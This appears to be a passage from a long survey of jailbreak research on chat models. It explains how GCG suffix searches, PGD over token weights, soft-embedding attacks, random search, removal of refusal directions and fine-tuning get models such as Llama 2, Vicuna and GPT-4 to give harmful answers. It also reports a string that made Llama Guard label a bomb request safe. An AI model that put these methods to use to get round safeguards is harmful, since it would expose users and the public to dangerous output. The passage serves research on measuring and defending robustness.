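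On 18 July, Meta (2023) released Llama 2, free for research and commercial use. The model card, *Llama 2 7b*, describes chat versions that Meta tuned for helpfulness and safety with example answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Companies trained their own chatbots in a similar way, so Llama 2 Chat was a more realistic test subject than Vicuna. The GCG paper, dated ten days later, already included results on it.

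### What the weights make possible

Someone with the weights can compute the gradients that GCG needs. They can also skip the search over tokens and change the embeddings directly. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* describes an attack that adjusts all the embeddings at once, with no limit on their size. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it forced the desired opening words for every request in Zou and colleagues' set, after an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes. GCG uses 500 steps, although forcing an opening is easier than getting a usable answer, and some of the replies got stuck repeating one phrase. Public chat interfaces normally accept only text, so this attack is possible only on models that the attacker can run.

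The weights also let an attacker compute exact probabilities. Suppose replacing one token in the prompt raises the probability that the reply starts with "Sure, here is" from one in a billion to one in a million. The model still refuses, but the attacker can see the thousandfold increase, which the replies alone wouldn't show, and keep the new token. GCG relies on many such improvements before the reply changes.

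To calculate the probability of a reply correctly, the attacker must know all the text that comes before it, including the markers around the user's message and any system prompt (instructions the developer places ahead of the conversation). A researcher who downloads a model can see the whole chat template and change it or leave out the system prompt, while the user of a commercial chatbot may not know what the company has added.

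Downloading a model also removes limits on the number of queries, which matters for a search as long as GCG's. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) reports that 500 rounds of GCG took about 12 hours on two high-end graphics processors. Later experiments used far more queries. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) collected about two million replies, ten to each of 10,329 prompts from each of 20 models. A company might block an account that sent that many harmful requests.

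A downloaded model also stays the same, while companies change closed models without announcing it. Even a fixed version of a closed model can be hard to measure. Angell and colleagues note that two versions of GPT-4 gave different replies to the same prompt, even at the setting that should make a model always choose its most probable token.

With open weights, researchers can examine what happens inside the model. *Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) describes small classifiers called probes that read a model's internal activations and predict, before it writes anything, whether it will refuse. In tests on two small models, probes on early layers cut the search time of an existing attack roughly in half without lowering its success rate.

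### Vicuna as a copy of ChatGPT

Zou and colleagues suggested that GPT-3.5 was easier to attack because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's replies. Image researchers knew that attacks transfer more readily between a model and its distilled copy, which is trained on the model's outputs, than between unrelated models.

The GCG paper includes some evidence that attacks on chat models also transfer better when the source model was trained on the target's replies. Zou and colleagues made a suffix using LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's replies, and it had a higher average success rate on a group of closed models than suffixes from other sources. However, an average over several targets doesn't show whether the suffix worked better on Claude itself. Distillation also can't explain why suffixes from Vicuna worked on PaLM-2, since Vicuna wasn't trained on PaLM-2's replies. Zou and colleagues suggested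 that language models trained on similar text might share some weaknesses.

Angell and colleagues tested the distillation account directly in 2025. They first needed a measure of how similar two models are. They gave each model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its internal activations four fifths of the way through the network. For every prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. If G₁ and G₂ are the resulting sets of prompt pairs for two models, the similarity is

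$$m = \frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}$$

which is the number of pairs on both lists divided by the number on at least one. A similarity of 0.28 means that the two models agree on about 44 of the 100 nearest prompts on average, and 0.42 means about 59.

They then trained a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" from a different family, using the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The student also trained on 5,120 of its own refusals to keep its ability to refuse. The teacher never received a harmful request. In one of three such pairs, Google's Gemma 2 taught Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and the similarity between the two models rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In the other two pairs, it rose by 0.10 to 0.12.

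In all three pairs, this training made jailbreaks that worked on the student more likely to work on the teacher, both for a fixed collection of jailbreaks and for new GCG suffixes made with the student. This is good evidence that copying a model's ordinary replies helps an attacker, even one who never sees how the model handles harmful requests. But all the teachers were open models, so the study supports the distillation account for GPT-3.5 only by analogy.

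A distilled copy can be much easier to attack than the original. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 on replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The copy gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of plain harmful requests, and the original gave none. But GCG quickly found suffixes that worked on the copy, while attacking the original was slow and difficult. The copy had learned to refuse harmful requests without learning to resist attacks. Vicuna could therefore be useful for finding attacks on GPT-3.5 and still be a poor guide to how robust GPT-3.5 was.

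### Transfer in later tests

Meade and colleagues used GCG to make suffixes with several combinations of open models and tested them on 13 models. They measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful replies. Suffixes made with Vicuna and Guanaco had no effect, on average, on Llama-2-7B-Chat and two other models trained on human or automated preferences. Suffixes made with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat did not work on the 13-billion-parameter version, or vice versa. The researchers did reproduce the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

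The results may depend on how many times the attacker runs the search. Meade and colleagues averaged over three suffixes and stopped each search after 24 hours, and some searches had not succeeded on any request by then. Huang, Shah and colleagues, in *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (NeurIPS workshop, 2024), made 50 suffixes on Llama 2 alone, each with a single harmful request. The best one worked on 92% of their harmful requests. Some of the 50 also transferred to other models, and the best rates were 86% on Mistral, 56% on Vicuna and 50% on GPT-3.5.

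Both findings can be true. A typical GCG run may produce a suffix of little general use, while one run in 50 produces a very good one. For an attacker who can try all 50, the best result matters most. But a researcher who reports only the best suffix for each target makes the method look more reliable than it is. The transfer to GPT-3.5 is also further evidence that distillation isn't necessary for transfer, since Meta tuned Llama 2 to human preferences rather than to copy ChatGPT.

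Huang and colleagues concluded that some suffixes switch off the model's tendency to refuse, rather than merely forcing a particular opening to its reply. This would explain why a suffix fitted to one request can work on others.

Image attacks transferred much less well. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tested image attacks on more than 40 open models that accept pictures. They optimised each picture so that the attacked model would give harmful and useful answers to many requests. This always succeeded on the attacked model, usually within 500 gradient steps, but the pictures never worked on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or language model. Pictures that worked on eight models at once also failed on every model outside the group.

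Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for conditions under which attacks would transfer. They used models that started from identical weights and differed only in some detail of later training. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, scored how harmful and useful the replies were.

| Model tested with the picture | Score |
|---|---|
| The model that the picture was made for | about 87.5% |
| Same starting weights, with additional training data | 40–60%, up from about 15% |
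| Same model after three rounds of training instead of one | about 40%, against about 30% with no attack |
| Same starting weights, trained in two stages instead of one | No transfer |

When the researchers made a picture using eight close relatives of the target, it scored close to the maximum on most targets. Similarity therefore helps image attacks too, but the models must be far more alike than Vicuna and GPT-3.5. An outside attacker is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a commercial model. Schaeffer and colleagues reported that they had failed to find transferable pictures, but they did not claim that none exist.

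Researchers had no firm explanation for why adversarial text transferred between chat models more readily than adversarial images. One possible reason is that all chat models learn from human text, so a given phrase has roughly the same meaning in each of them. Some GCG suffixes contain readable fragments, such as a request to repeat the first sentence with the word "Sure". A picture is converted into embeddings, and embeddings that affect one model have no particular meaning in another.

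A second explanation is that the search fits the picture too closely to the model it uses. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes this to the usual loss, whose value jumps sharply with small changes to the picture. The paper reports that pictures do transfer when made with its method, UltraBreak, which smooths the loss and restricts the search. Zou and colleagues had also seen overfitting in text. Their suffixes became more successful against closed models during the first half of the search and then less successful, although the loss on the open models did not get worse.

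### How much depends on the model tested

An attack's success rate can vary widely from one open model to another. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) gives results for GCG and another prompt attack, SAA, on the same set of harmful requests. The last column gives results for an attack that edits the model's internal activations.

| Model | GCG | SAA | Removing refusal directions |
|---|---|---|---|
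| Llama 2 7B | 32.7% | 57.9% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.9% | 91.2% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.3% | 82.4% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.4% | 94.3% | 96.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.0% | 93.7% | 96.3% |

GCG's success rate ranges from 2% to 79% depending on the model, so it would look strong if tested only on Qwen and useless if tested only on Llama 3. Llama 3 would also look very robust if GCG were the only attack tried, but SAA succeeds on it 91% of the time. Carlini and colleagues had found the same problem with ARCA in June 2023, when a weak attack made a model look safe.

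Vicuna was an especially easy target. Even with no attack, it gave harmful answers to 12% of the requests that Meade and colleagues tried. Results on Vicuna alone may therefore be weak evidence about models with more safety training.

Deployed chatbots also have parts that a downloaded model lacks, such as the filter that Zou and colleagues noticed on Claude's website but not in its API. An attack that works on the weights may therefore fail against the whole service. Meade and colleagues put their results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in an appendix because they did not know which filters or system prompts OpenAI used, or whether it had already blocked the published suffixes.

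### Attackers who can change the model

Anyone who has a chat model's weights can also retrain it. Image researchers rarely had to consider this because, as Rando and colleagues point out, an attacker allowed to retrain an image classifier could trivially make it inaccurate. They therefore usually assumed that the attacker could read the weights but not change them. An attacker who wants forbidden information from a chat model, however, can use an altered copy, provided that the copy retains that information.

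One method removes refusals without a long search for a suffix. It finds a direction in the model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and removes the part of each activation that lies along it. A single direction isn't always enough. On Llama 2 7B, removing one had no effect, while removing several gave the 59.1% in the table. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that removing one direction was enough for the smaller versions of Qwen 3, but the version with 8 billion parameters needed at least three removed before it answered more than half of the harmful requests.

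Developers have tried to make open models resist such changes, with limited success. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on one defence, summarises earlier tests in which fine-tuning was the most effective attack and existing defences worked less well when the attack was varied.

Someone who has downloaded Llama 2 and wants harmful answers has little use for a GCG suffix, because they can change the weights or the embeddings, or use a model that nobody trained to refuse. The attack's success rate still shows how well the model's training withstands a determined search for such suffixes, which is what researchers want to know about models whose weights are private.

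Prompt attacks on open models matter when a company builds one into a product, because the product's users can send text but cannot change the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that such companies inherit the model's weaknesses, including its vulnerability to adversarial attacks. The original developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

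### Test subjects in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, newer models had largely replaced Vicuna. Angell and colleagues used Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen 2.5. *SOM Directions are Better than One* covers several of the same families, and *Refusal Before Decoding* reports on a small Llama 3.2 and two Qwen models. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), on jailbreaks spread over several messages, uses the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. Qwen appears in all of these studies and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, was the top open-weight family on Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking, in August 2025.

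The report estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones. This makes open models better stand-ins for closed ones than they were in 2023, but the attack papers mostly use small versions. The largest model in *Refusal Before Decoding* has 27 billion parameters.

Tuning an attack to one model can still make it transfer less well to others. *Not All Turns Matter* trains a program to write the attacker's messages. Penalising the program whenever the target refused raised its success rate on that target from 87.8% to 90.8%, but lowered it on other models. The paper recommends the penalty only for attackers who don't need transfer.

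Huang and colleagues' improved attack gives some evidence that text suffixes still transferred to closed models after 2023. They added a term to GCG's loss that directly targets refusal, which raised the attack's success rate on Llama 3 from 2% to 56%. The same suffixes worked on 86% of requests to GPT-3.5, 36% to GPT-4 and 22% to GPT-4o, the newest of the three. The lower rates on newer models could mean that OpenAI's training had improved, or that those models had less in common with Llama. These figures are from 2024 and can't be carried over to the closed systems of 2026. If the same test failed on one of those systems, an outsider would not know whether the model had resisted the suffix or a filter had blocked it.

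## Who changed subject, and the reasons they gave

By the end of 2023, anyone with suitable hardware could download a chat model and try to jailbreak it, and researchers who had spent years on image classifiers were among the first to publish on this. Author lists show which of them changed subject. Their motives are harder to establish, because researchers rarely say why they took up a problem, though they often explain why it matters.

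### The same names on both kinds of paper

The clearest overlap in authorship is between two benchmarks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public ranking of robust image classifiers. Four of its eight authors, Francesco Croce, Maksym Andriushchenko, Vikash Sehwag and Edoardo Debenedetti, were equal lead authors. In April 2024, *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) set up a similar ranking for jailbreak attacks and defences. Its twelve authors include all four, along with Nicolas Flammarion from the RobustBench team and Florian Tramèr, who had helped to break thirteen image defences in 2020. The other six worked at the University of Pennsylvania.

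One of those six, Alexander Robey, changed subject during his doctorate. His thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), begins with three chapters on small perturbations and ends with three on jailbreaks. In the early chapters he trains classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 8/255 and compares his own attack with AutoAttack. The last three cover an attack called PAIR, a defence called SmoothLLM, and JailbreakBench. Hamed Hassani and George Pappas, who supervised the thesis, also worked on JailbreakBench.

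Two members of Robey's thesis committee, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, had also moved from image classifiers to language models. In 2018 they published a way to train image classifiers so that one can prove that no change to a picture within a given bound alters the answer. Kolter also co-wrote *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), in which a classifier labels many noisy copies of a picture and the most common label becomes the answer. The larger the majority, the larger the change to the picture that is guaranteed not to alter that answer. Wong later worked on JailbreakBench and Kolter on GCG.

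| Researcher | Work on images | Work on chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter | Provable defences (2018), randomized smoothing (2019) | GCG (2023) |
| Eric Wong | Provable defences (2018) | JailbreakBench (2024) |
| Croce, Andriushchenko, Sehwag, Debenedetti, Flammarion | RobustBench (2020) | JailbreakBench (2024) |
| Alexander Robey | Adversarial training, in his thesis | PAIR and SmoothLLM (2023), JailbreakBench (2024) |
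| Hamed Hassani, George Pappas | Supervised Robey's thesis | JailbreakBench (2024) |
| Florian Tramèr | Adaptive attacks on thirteen defences (2020) | JailbreakBench (2024) |
| Nicholas Carlini | Attacks on ten detectors (2017) and on conference defences (2018) | Image and text attacks on chat models (June 2023), GCG |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Adversarial training with Mądry (2017) | Image and text attacks on chat models (June 2023) |

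At least ten of JailbreakBench's twelve authors had therefore written or supervised work on image robustness. We can't infer from this what share of the image community moved, because people who had built one robustness benchmark were likely to build the next, and we would expect the overlap to be largest in JailbreakBench. Estimating that share would require following everyone who published on image robustness, including those who published once and left. The three RobustBench authors who did not co-write JailbreakBench may have stayed with images or moved to another subject.

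These researchers also may not think they changed subject. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic and wrote that he would continue his research on adversarial machine learning. For him, that field includes attacks on both images and chat models.

### The stalled image benchmark

In a talk in December 2023, Kolter said that he had worked on adversarial attacks for quite a while and "thought I was finally out", but that he had returned to them because of language models. Later in the talk he said that he had worked extensively on the image problem and that the field had made little or no progress in ten years. The GCG paper had noted that the known defences reduced ordinary performance too much for anyone to use them. The lack of progress may explain why Kolter had wanted to leave, but he gave no reason himself.

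Kolter thought he had seen the same trade-off at OpenAI. About two months before the talk, his attacks had stopped working on ChatGPT, which would begin a harmful answer and then retract it. Later ChatGPT stopped retracting its answers. Kolter guessed that the company had added a moderation model and then removed it because it interfered with ordinary use, though he said he could not confirm this.

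Similarly, in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* Carlini presented the plateau in image scores as a warning to alignment researchers, not as his reason for changing subject. He also told them that their problem was harder than his had been, so he is unlikely to have turned to jailbreaks only to find a more tractable problem.

Carlini came closer to a personal reason in an early 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*. He said that he now broke image defences by going through the list of things he had broken before and finding which pattern the new one fitted. "I'm not developing new science," he said of this work. One defence from 2024 had taken him an hour or two to break. The interviewer had counted 21 papers with Carlini's name on them that year, and Carlini thought only two or three were about breaking particular defences. So the image problem had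 stalled, with defenders unable to raise the scores much and the best-known attacker no longer learning much from defeating them.

In the same interview he explained why the benchmark scores did not impress him. If a classifier is right 70% of the time under attack, he said, an attacker who tries four times will probably succeed. Assuming the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The record network lowers it only to about 70%. But Carlini said he kept breaking image defences because he enjoyed it.

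The RobustBench group's motive has to be inferred from the order of their papers. In December 2023, Debenedetti, Andriushchenko, Sehwag and colleagues described the state of image robustness as "far from satisfactory" and urged the community to find more creative approaches to it. Four months later these three published JailbreakBench. They may have given up on image robustness, but their call for new approaches suggests otherwise. Researchers often work on several projects at once, so the two papers may also have overlapped.

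The timing suggests that slow progress on the benchmark was not the main cause. Scores had been rising slowly since late 2020, but image researchers did not begin publishing jailbreak papers in large numbers until mid-2023. The slowdown may have made them more willing to change subject, but something else must have determined when they did.

### A target in public use

The most direct statement of a changed motive is in the slides for a 2023 talk at a computer-security conference, *Computer security in the age of large language models* (Carlini, 2023). Carlini wrote that five years earlier he had thought the research would improve safety "in some distant future", and that this was no longer so because companies were about to deploy machine learning on a massive scale. In 2018, five years before the talk, he, Athalye and Wagner were breaking that year's conference defences. The statement is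 valuable because Carlini compares his own view at two dates, but it covers machine-learning security as a whole, of which jailbreaks were only one part.

Another part of the talk shows what he meant by a real target. LAION, a public collection used to train image models, lists web addresses and captions rather than storing the pictures. Some of the addresses are on domains whose registration has lapsed, which anyone can buy. Carlini bought enough of these to control 0.01% of the collection. In a list of five billion pictures, that would be about half a million he could replace with anything he liked. The attack needed no invisible pixel changes, and the people who trained on the list were real potential victims.

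In his 2025 post, Carlini also mentions the use of models, but mainly explains why he changed employers. He left Google DeepMind because its leadership had made it harder to publish security research. He chose Anthropic over a university or a new non-profit mostly because he could influence the design of large models before their release.

Kolter had a more qualified view of why the target mattered. He opened his December 2023 talk by asking ChatGPT how to hot-wire a car, and it refused. He then added a suffix that he had warned the audience worked only about half the time, and it worked on the first try. He asked whether anyone should care, since the internet already contains worse, and conceded that for chatbots it mostly did not matter. He added that he had no idea whether the instructions were correct.

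Kolter worried about companies building chat models into larger systems that read text from strangers. An attacker can plant instructions in such text, a threat that researchers call prompt injection and that Carlini and colleagues had described in June. Kolter compared this to running untrusted code. He also described Llama Guard, a model that Meta had released the previous Thursday to label conversations as safe or unsafe. His group ran GCG on it the same day and found a string that made it label a request for bomb instructions as safe. Kolter said it labeled anything as safe once the string was attached.

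In the slides for *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, a talk on chatbots and robots, Robey asks who in the audience has used a language model and quotes a Goldman Sachs report on the "mass adoption" of generative AI. This is how he explained the topic's importance to listeners in 2024, and it may or may not be what drew him to it in 2023.

Image researchers had made statements of this kind too, which weakens them as evidence. The abstract of Robey's thesis justifies all its parts, including the image chapters, by the widespread use of deep learning in safety-critical applications. Gilmer and colleagues had looked for the attackers that such claims imply and found no compelling example. By 2023, though, the claim had become easy to check, because people were jailbreaking ChatGPT for fun and posting the results.

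Companies also wanted research on attacking language models, though they had rarely used image defences. Chao and colleagues report that within two months of JailbreakBench's first release, other researchers, including Google's Gemini 1.5 team, were using its prompts and data.

Of the three possible reasons, only public use changed at the right time. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and image researchers were publishing attacks on chat models by the following summer. The timing doesn't prove that practical importance motivated them, because a popular product also brings press coverage, citations and job offers, which people seldom mention in talks. The New York Times wrote about GCG within days, while papers about CIFAR-10 rarely received such coverage.

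### What they could bring with them

Image researchers could also move to language models because some of what they knew still applied. Carlini described nearly every automated attack he had worked on as a choice of what to optimise and how. He said the main lesson of his career was to choose the simplest objective, because it is easy to debug and gets an attacker most of the way to a working attack. He learned this partly from a competing group led by Mądry. Carlini and Wagner had devised an elaborate way to balance fooling an image classifier against keeping the change to the image small. Within about a year, Mądry's group replaced it with a plain limit on the size of the change and kept Carlini's objective and optimiser.

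Kolter similarly called GCG "about the simplest thing you could possibly do" with gradient information, and said that nothing more sophisticated his group had tried worked much better. He had done a lot of work on optimising over discrete choices, but he said the jailbreak problem has little structure for such methods to exploit.

He also credited HotFlip and AutoPrompt with the central idea, and both came from people who worked on text. The image researchers therefore had to borrow a tool from language processing before their own habits helped much. AutoPrompt had been public since 2020, so the availability of methods can't explain why they changed subject in 2023.

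Some of the theory also carried over. Kolter drew on an idea of Mądry's about images to suggest why suffixes made on open models work on ChatGPT. Images contain patterns that mean nothing to people but help a classifier label new images correctly. Mądry calls these non-robust features. Attacks can exploit them, and different networks learn the same ones because they are in the data. Kolter suggested that strange token sequences might work similarly, since all large language models train on much the same text, but he said of the transfer that "we actually don't know".

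Robey's group at Pennsylvania shows how quickly people with this training could start work on language models. JailbreakBench's ranking dates GCG to 27 July 2023 and the group's own attack, PAIR, to 12 October, eleven weeks later. The group also published SmoothLLM that year. PAIR owes little to pixel attacks, because it uses no gradients and has one language model write and revise jailbreak prompts for another. The group's experience may have helped it more in defining the problem and measuring success than in finding the attack.

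Carlini's experience with students suggests that the methods were hard to adapt. In 2024 he advised a project in which students showed that open models could still be retrained for harmful purposes, even though the developers had tried to make this impossible. He said the project drew on lessons from a decade of adversarial examples, but many of the techniques were very different and took the students a lot of effort. That summer he told the alignment researchers that he could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, but he thought nobody could do this for a language-model defence.

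Familiar methods help explain why these researchers could publish early. Kolter and Carlini described these methods as their way of working, but neither gave them as a reason for choosing language models.

### Those who stayed and those already there

Research on image robustness continued after its best-known figures turned to chat models. Croce and colleagues counted more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples in the early years of RobustBench, and Carlini put the number above 9,000 in July 2024. The two counts may not cover exactly the same literature, but they suggest that the field was still growing while some of its leading members published on other topics. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024), which appeared seven months after GCG, is about scaling randomized smoothing.

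Researchers had good reasons to keep working on images. Croce and colleagues list uses for robust image classifiers that are unrelated to attackers. These classifiers can be better starting points for learning new tasks, and it is easier to see what they respond to. Robustness methods can also make some image generators more stable to train. A slow benchmark matters less to someone who wants robust networks for these purposes. Theoretical questions also remained open. Bunzel, writing in 2026, contrasts work that holds that robustness inherently reduces ordinary accuracy with later work that claims to reconcile the two.

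Others combined image robustness with language-model security. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) uses the classic image attack, bounded changes to pictures, on chat models that accept images. It tests whether a model resists such attacks better when it uses more computation to answer. One of the models had an image encoder with only light adversarial training. Extra computation helped this model very little until the researchers reduced the perturbation bound to 16/255, and then it helped noticeably. At that bound, even models with no adversarial training benefited.

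Some of the apparent movers had already worked on language models before 2023. Carlini, for example, changed his emphasis more than his field. In 2020 he showed that GPT-2 could memorise personal information from its training data and repeat it. In his 2023 slides he listed this kind of leak as one of three main threats to machine learning, alongside altered inputs and poisoned training data. He introduced himself to the alignment workshop as a computer-security person, and by that description image models were just one kind of system he attacked.

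The study of jailbreaks also began outside image research. Chao and colleagues trace it to prompts that people wrote by hand from 2022 on, some of them collected on a crowd-sourced website. The automated attacks they survey include genetic algorithms, random search, translating the request into languages with little training data, and using a second language model to rephrase it. Few of these depend on gradients, and the gradient methods that GCG built on came from language processing.

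The alignment community was already trying to make models refuse harmful requests, so it had its own interest in the problem. Carlini told the 2024 workshop that he probably knew less about alignment than almost anyone else in the room.

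## Searching over text after the first suffix attack

Projected gradient descent (PGD) breaks an undefended image classifier in a few steps and needs little tuning. GCG, the suffix search from July 2023, runs the model about 256,000 times to find one suffix, and its success rate varies widely between models. Many researchers have since tried to develop a text attack as fast and reliable as PGD. *Claudini* (March 2026) collected more than thirty published methods for the same task. Some swap tokens as GCG does, some treat the choice of token as a continuous variable, and some use no gradient at all.

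### Why a token gradient misleads

GCG ranks swaps with the kind of estimate that HotFlip introduced. If a token with embedding e′ replaces one with embedding e, the estimated loss L is

$$L(e') \approx L(e) + \nabla L(e) \cdot (e' - e)$$

This estimate extends the slope at e in a straight line to e′. *GlitchMiner* (2024) points out that such an estimate is most accurate close to the starting point. An image attack stays close because it can change a pixel by an arbitrarily small amount, but a token swap has to go all the way to another token.

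Suppose the loss along one direction is (x − 1)² and the current token lies at x = 0, where the loss is 1 and the slope is −2. For a move of 2/255, the step that Mądry and colleagues used on images, the slope gives a drop in loss of 0.0157, which is within half a percent of the true drop. Now suppose the only other tokens lie at 0.8 and 5. By the same linear estimate, the loss would fall by 1.6 at the nearer token and by 10 at the farther one, so an attacker who relied on the gradient would choose the farther one. But the loss actually falls by 0.96 at the nearer token and rises by 15 at the farther one.

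Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, so direction matters too. The estimate multiplies the length of the jump by how closely it follows the downhill direction, so a long jump at an angle can outrank a short one straight downhill. *TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies this as a basic flaw in GCG's ranking and scores candidates by direction instead.

*ADAPT* (2026) measured how useful the gradient's ranking of token swaps is in the related task of finding text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a language model. The swaps that helped were spread almost evenly over the ranks, though the very top ranks had more than their share. The gradient estimate also overrated some common tokens and underrated others that lowered the loss. Jailbreak losses may behave somewhat differently.

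GCG succeeds despite this because it uses the gradient only to make a shortlist, then computes the true loss of hundreds of candidates. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one and leaves the rest of GCG unchanged. The prediction need not be exact because GCG still uses the true loss to choose each swap, but computing those losses accounts for most of its 256,000 runs.

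### Continuous token choices, projected back

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, adapted the image attack itself to text. At every position in the suffix, they store a weight for each token in the vocabulary. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. An ordinary prompt puts all the weight at each position on one token, but during the search a position may hold 60% of one token and 40% of another, and the model receives the corresponding blend of embeddings.

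1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.
2. Replace the result with the nearest valid set of weights. This is the projection.
3. If the weight is still spread over too many tokens, concentrate it on fewer.
4. Take the heaviest token at each position, compute the loss of that real prompt, and keep the prompt if it is the best so far.

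For example, a step might leave three tokens with weights of 0.9, 0.4 and −0.1. The projection changes these to the nearest valid weights, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, which eliminates the third token. This helps because the search must end with a single token at each position. For one prompt, the method reduced the possibilities from about 65,000 tokens per position to about 10.

The attack by Geisler and colleagues succeeded on 87% of requests to a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model after 60 seconds, compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA, the older continuous method that Carlini and colleagues had tried in June 2023. It ran about 28 steps per second, compared with 0.3 for GCG. Part of that speed came from attacking 25 requests at once and dividing the time among them. Geisler and colleagues also tuned the attack on Vicuna and counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

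The same group later compared the two algorithms on harder models in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025). On Llama 3 8B, PGD succeeded on 57% of requests and GCG on 35%. On Llama 2 7B, PGD succeeded on only 17% and GCG on 32%. The continuous attack is fast, but its success still depends on the model.

Blended tokens are hard to convert back into real ones, because a blend of two tokens may have exactly the effect the attacker wants while neither token has it alone. Geisler and colleagues acknowledged that their search sometimes ran for many steps without finding a better real prompt, and that real prompts were much harder to find than blended ones.

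### Attacking the embeddings directly

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, left out the return to real tokens. They append a few embeddings to the request and adjust the numbers in them:

$$e^{t+1} = e^{t} - \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_e L\right)$$

This is the image update with two changes. The sign is negative because the attacker wants to make the chosen opening more likely, and there is no projection because nothing limits the size of the change. All the appended embeddings change at once. The model began with the agreeable opening after an average of nine steps.

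A single set of embeddings could also work on many requests. Schwinn and colleagues fitted one to a quarter of their harmful requests and tested it on the rest. It succeeded on 93.6% after 90 steps, while retraining Llama 2 for 50 steps to remove its refusals succeeded on 88.8% and took four times as much memory. However, embeddings from the last step worked less often than earlier ones. On Vicuna, the success rate of a shared set also fell from 87.1% to 71.2% as the number of attacked tokens grew. The researchers did not check whether the answers were correct.

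They also used the attack to test whether a model had really forgotten something. Other researchers had retrained Llama 2 to forget Harry Potter, after which it scored 3.6% on 55 questions about the books, compared with 34.5% for the original model. Under attack, the retrained model scored 30.9%. It got several attempts at each question, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the knowledge was clearly still in the model.

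Attacking a model's input embeddings directly comes closest to PGD on images in speed and reliability. However, most of the embeddings this attack finds correspond to no text, so nobody can type them into a chatbot. The attack can show what a model's weights still contain, but even when it succeeds, a low success rate for text attacks on the same model may be accurate.

### Random search, borrowed from Square Attack

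In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), Maksym Andriushchenko, Francesco Croce and Nicolas Flammarion gave the success of Square Attack on images as one reason for trying random search on text. They had worked with Matthias Hein on Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that fools image classifiers without gradients. Their attack on language models places the request in a handwritten template and adds a suffix. It then changes a few neighbouring tokens in the suffix at random and keeps the change if the model becomes more likely to start its reply with "Sure". It repeats this step up to 10,000 times.

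The method tests random changes directly instead of relying on the misleading estimate. It needs only the probability of one token, and OpenAI's API returned the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at the time, so the attack could run directly on GPT-4 Turbo, which GCG could not do. Most random changes are useless, but testing each one takes only one run of the model.

A good starting point mattered a great deal. When searching for a suffix that would work on a difficult request, the researchers often started from one that had already worked on an easier request. The table shows how many of 50 harmful requests succeeded, as judged by GPT-4.

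| Model | Template alone | With random search | With random search from an earlier suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
| R2D2 7B | 8% | – | 12% |

R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, also resisted this search. The researchers then switched to a template containing an example of a harmful answer, which worked on 90% of requests without any search and on 100% with it. For GPT-4o they also had to rewrite the template. They concluded that no single approach worked well enough on every model, so the attack's reliability came partly from people studying each model and adapting the method to it. *SOM Directions are Better than One* later tested this attack under the name SAA, and its success still varied from model to model.

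Anthropic's API did not report probabilities, so random search could not run on Claude. Suffixes transferred from GPT-4 succeeded for all 50 requests on Claude 3 Sonnet but for none on Claude 3 Opus. For Opus, the researchers used a feature that let the caller write the beginning of the reply, so they did not need a search.

Random search also does better when the attacker can rule out most tokens in advance. In a 2024 competition, contestants had to find the secret trigger that the organisers had planted in each of five versions of Llama 2. A vocabulary of 32,001 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers. Andriushchenko and his co-authors, who won, reasoned that training would have moved the trigger tokens' embeddings unusually far, so they compared embeddings across the five models to find those tokens. For four of the models, this left between 33 and 62 candidate tokens each, or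 fewer than a billion five-token triggers.

### One model writes prompts for another

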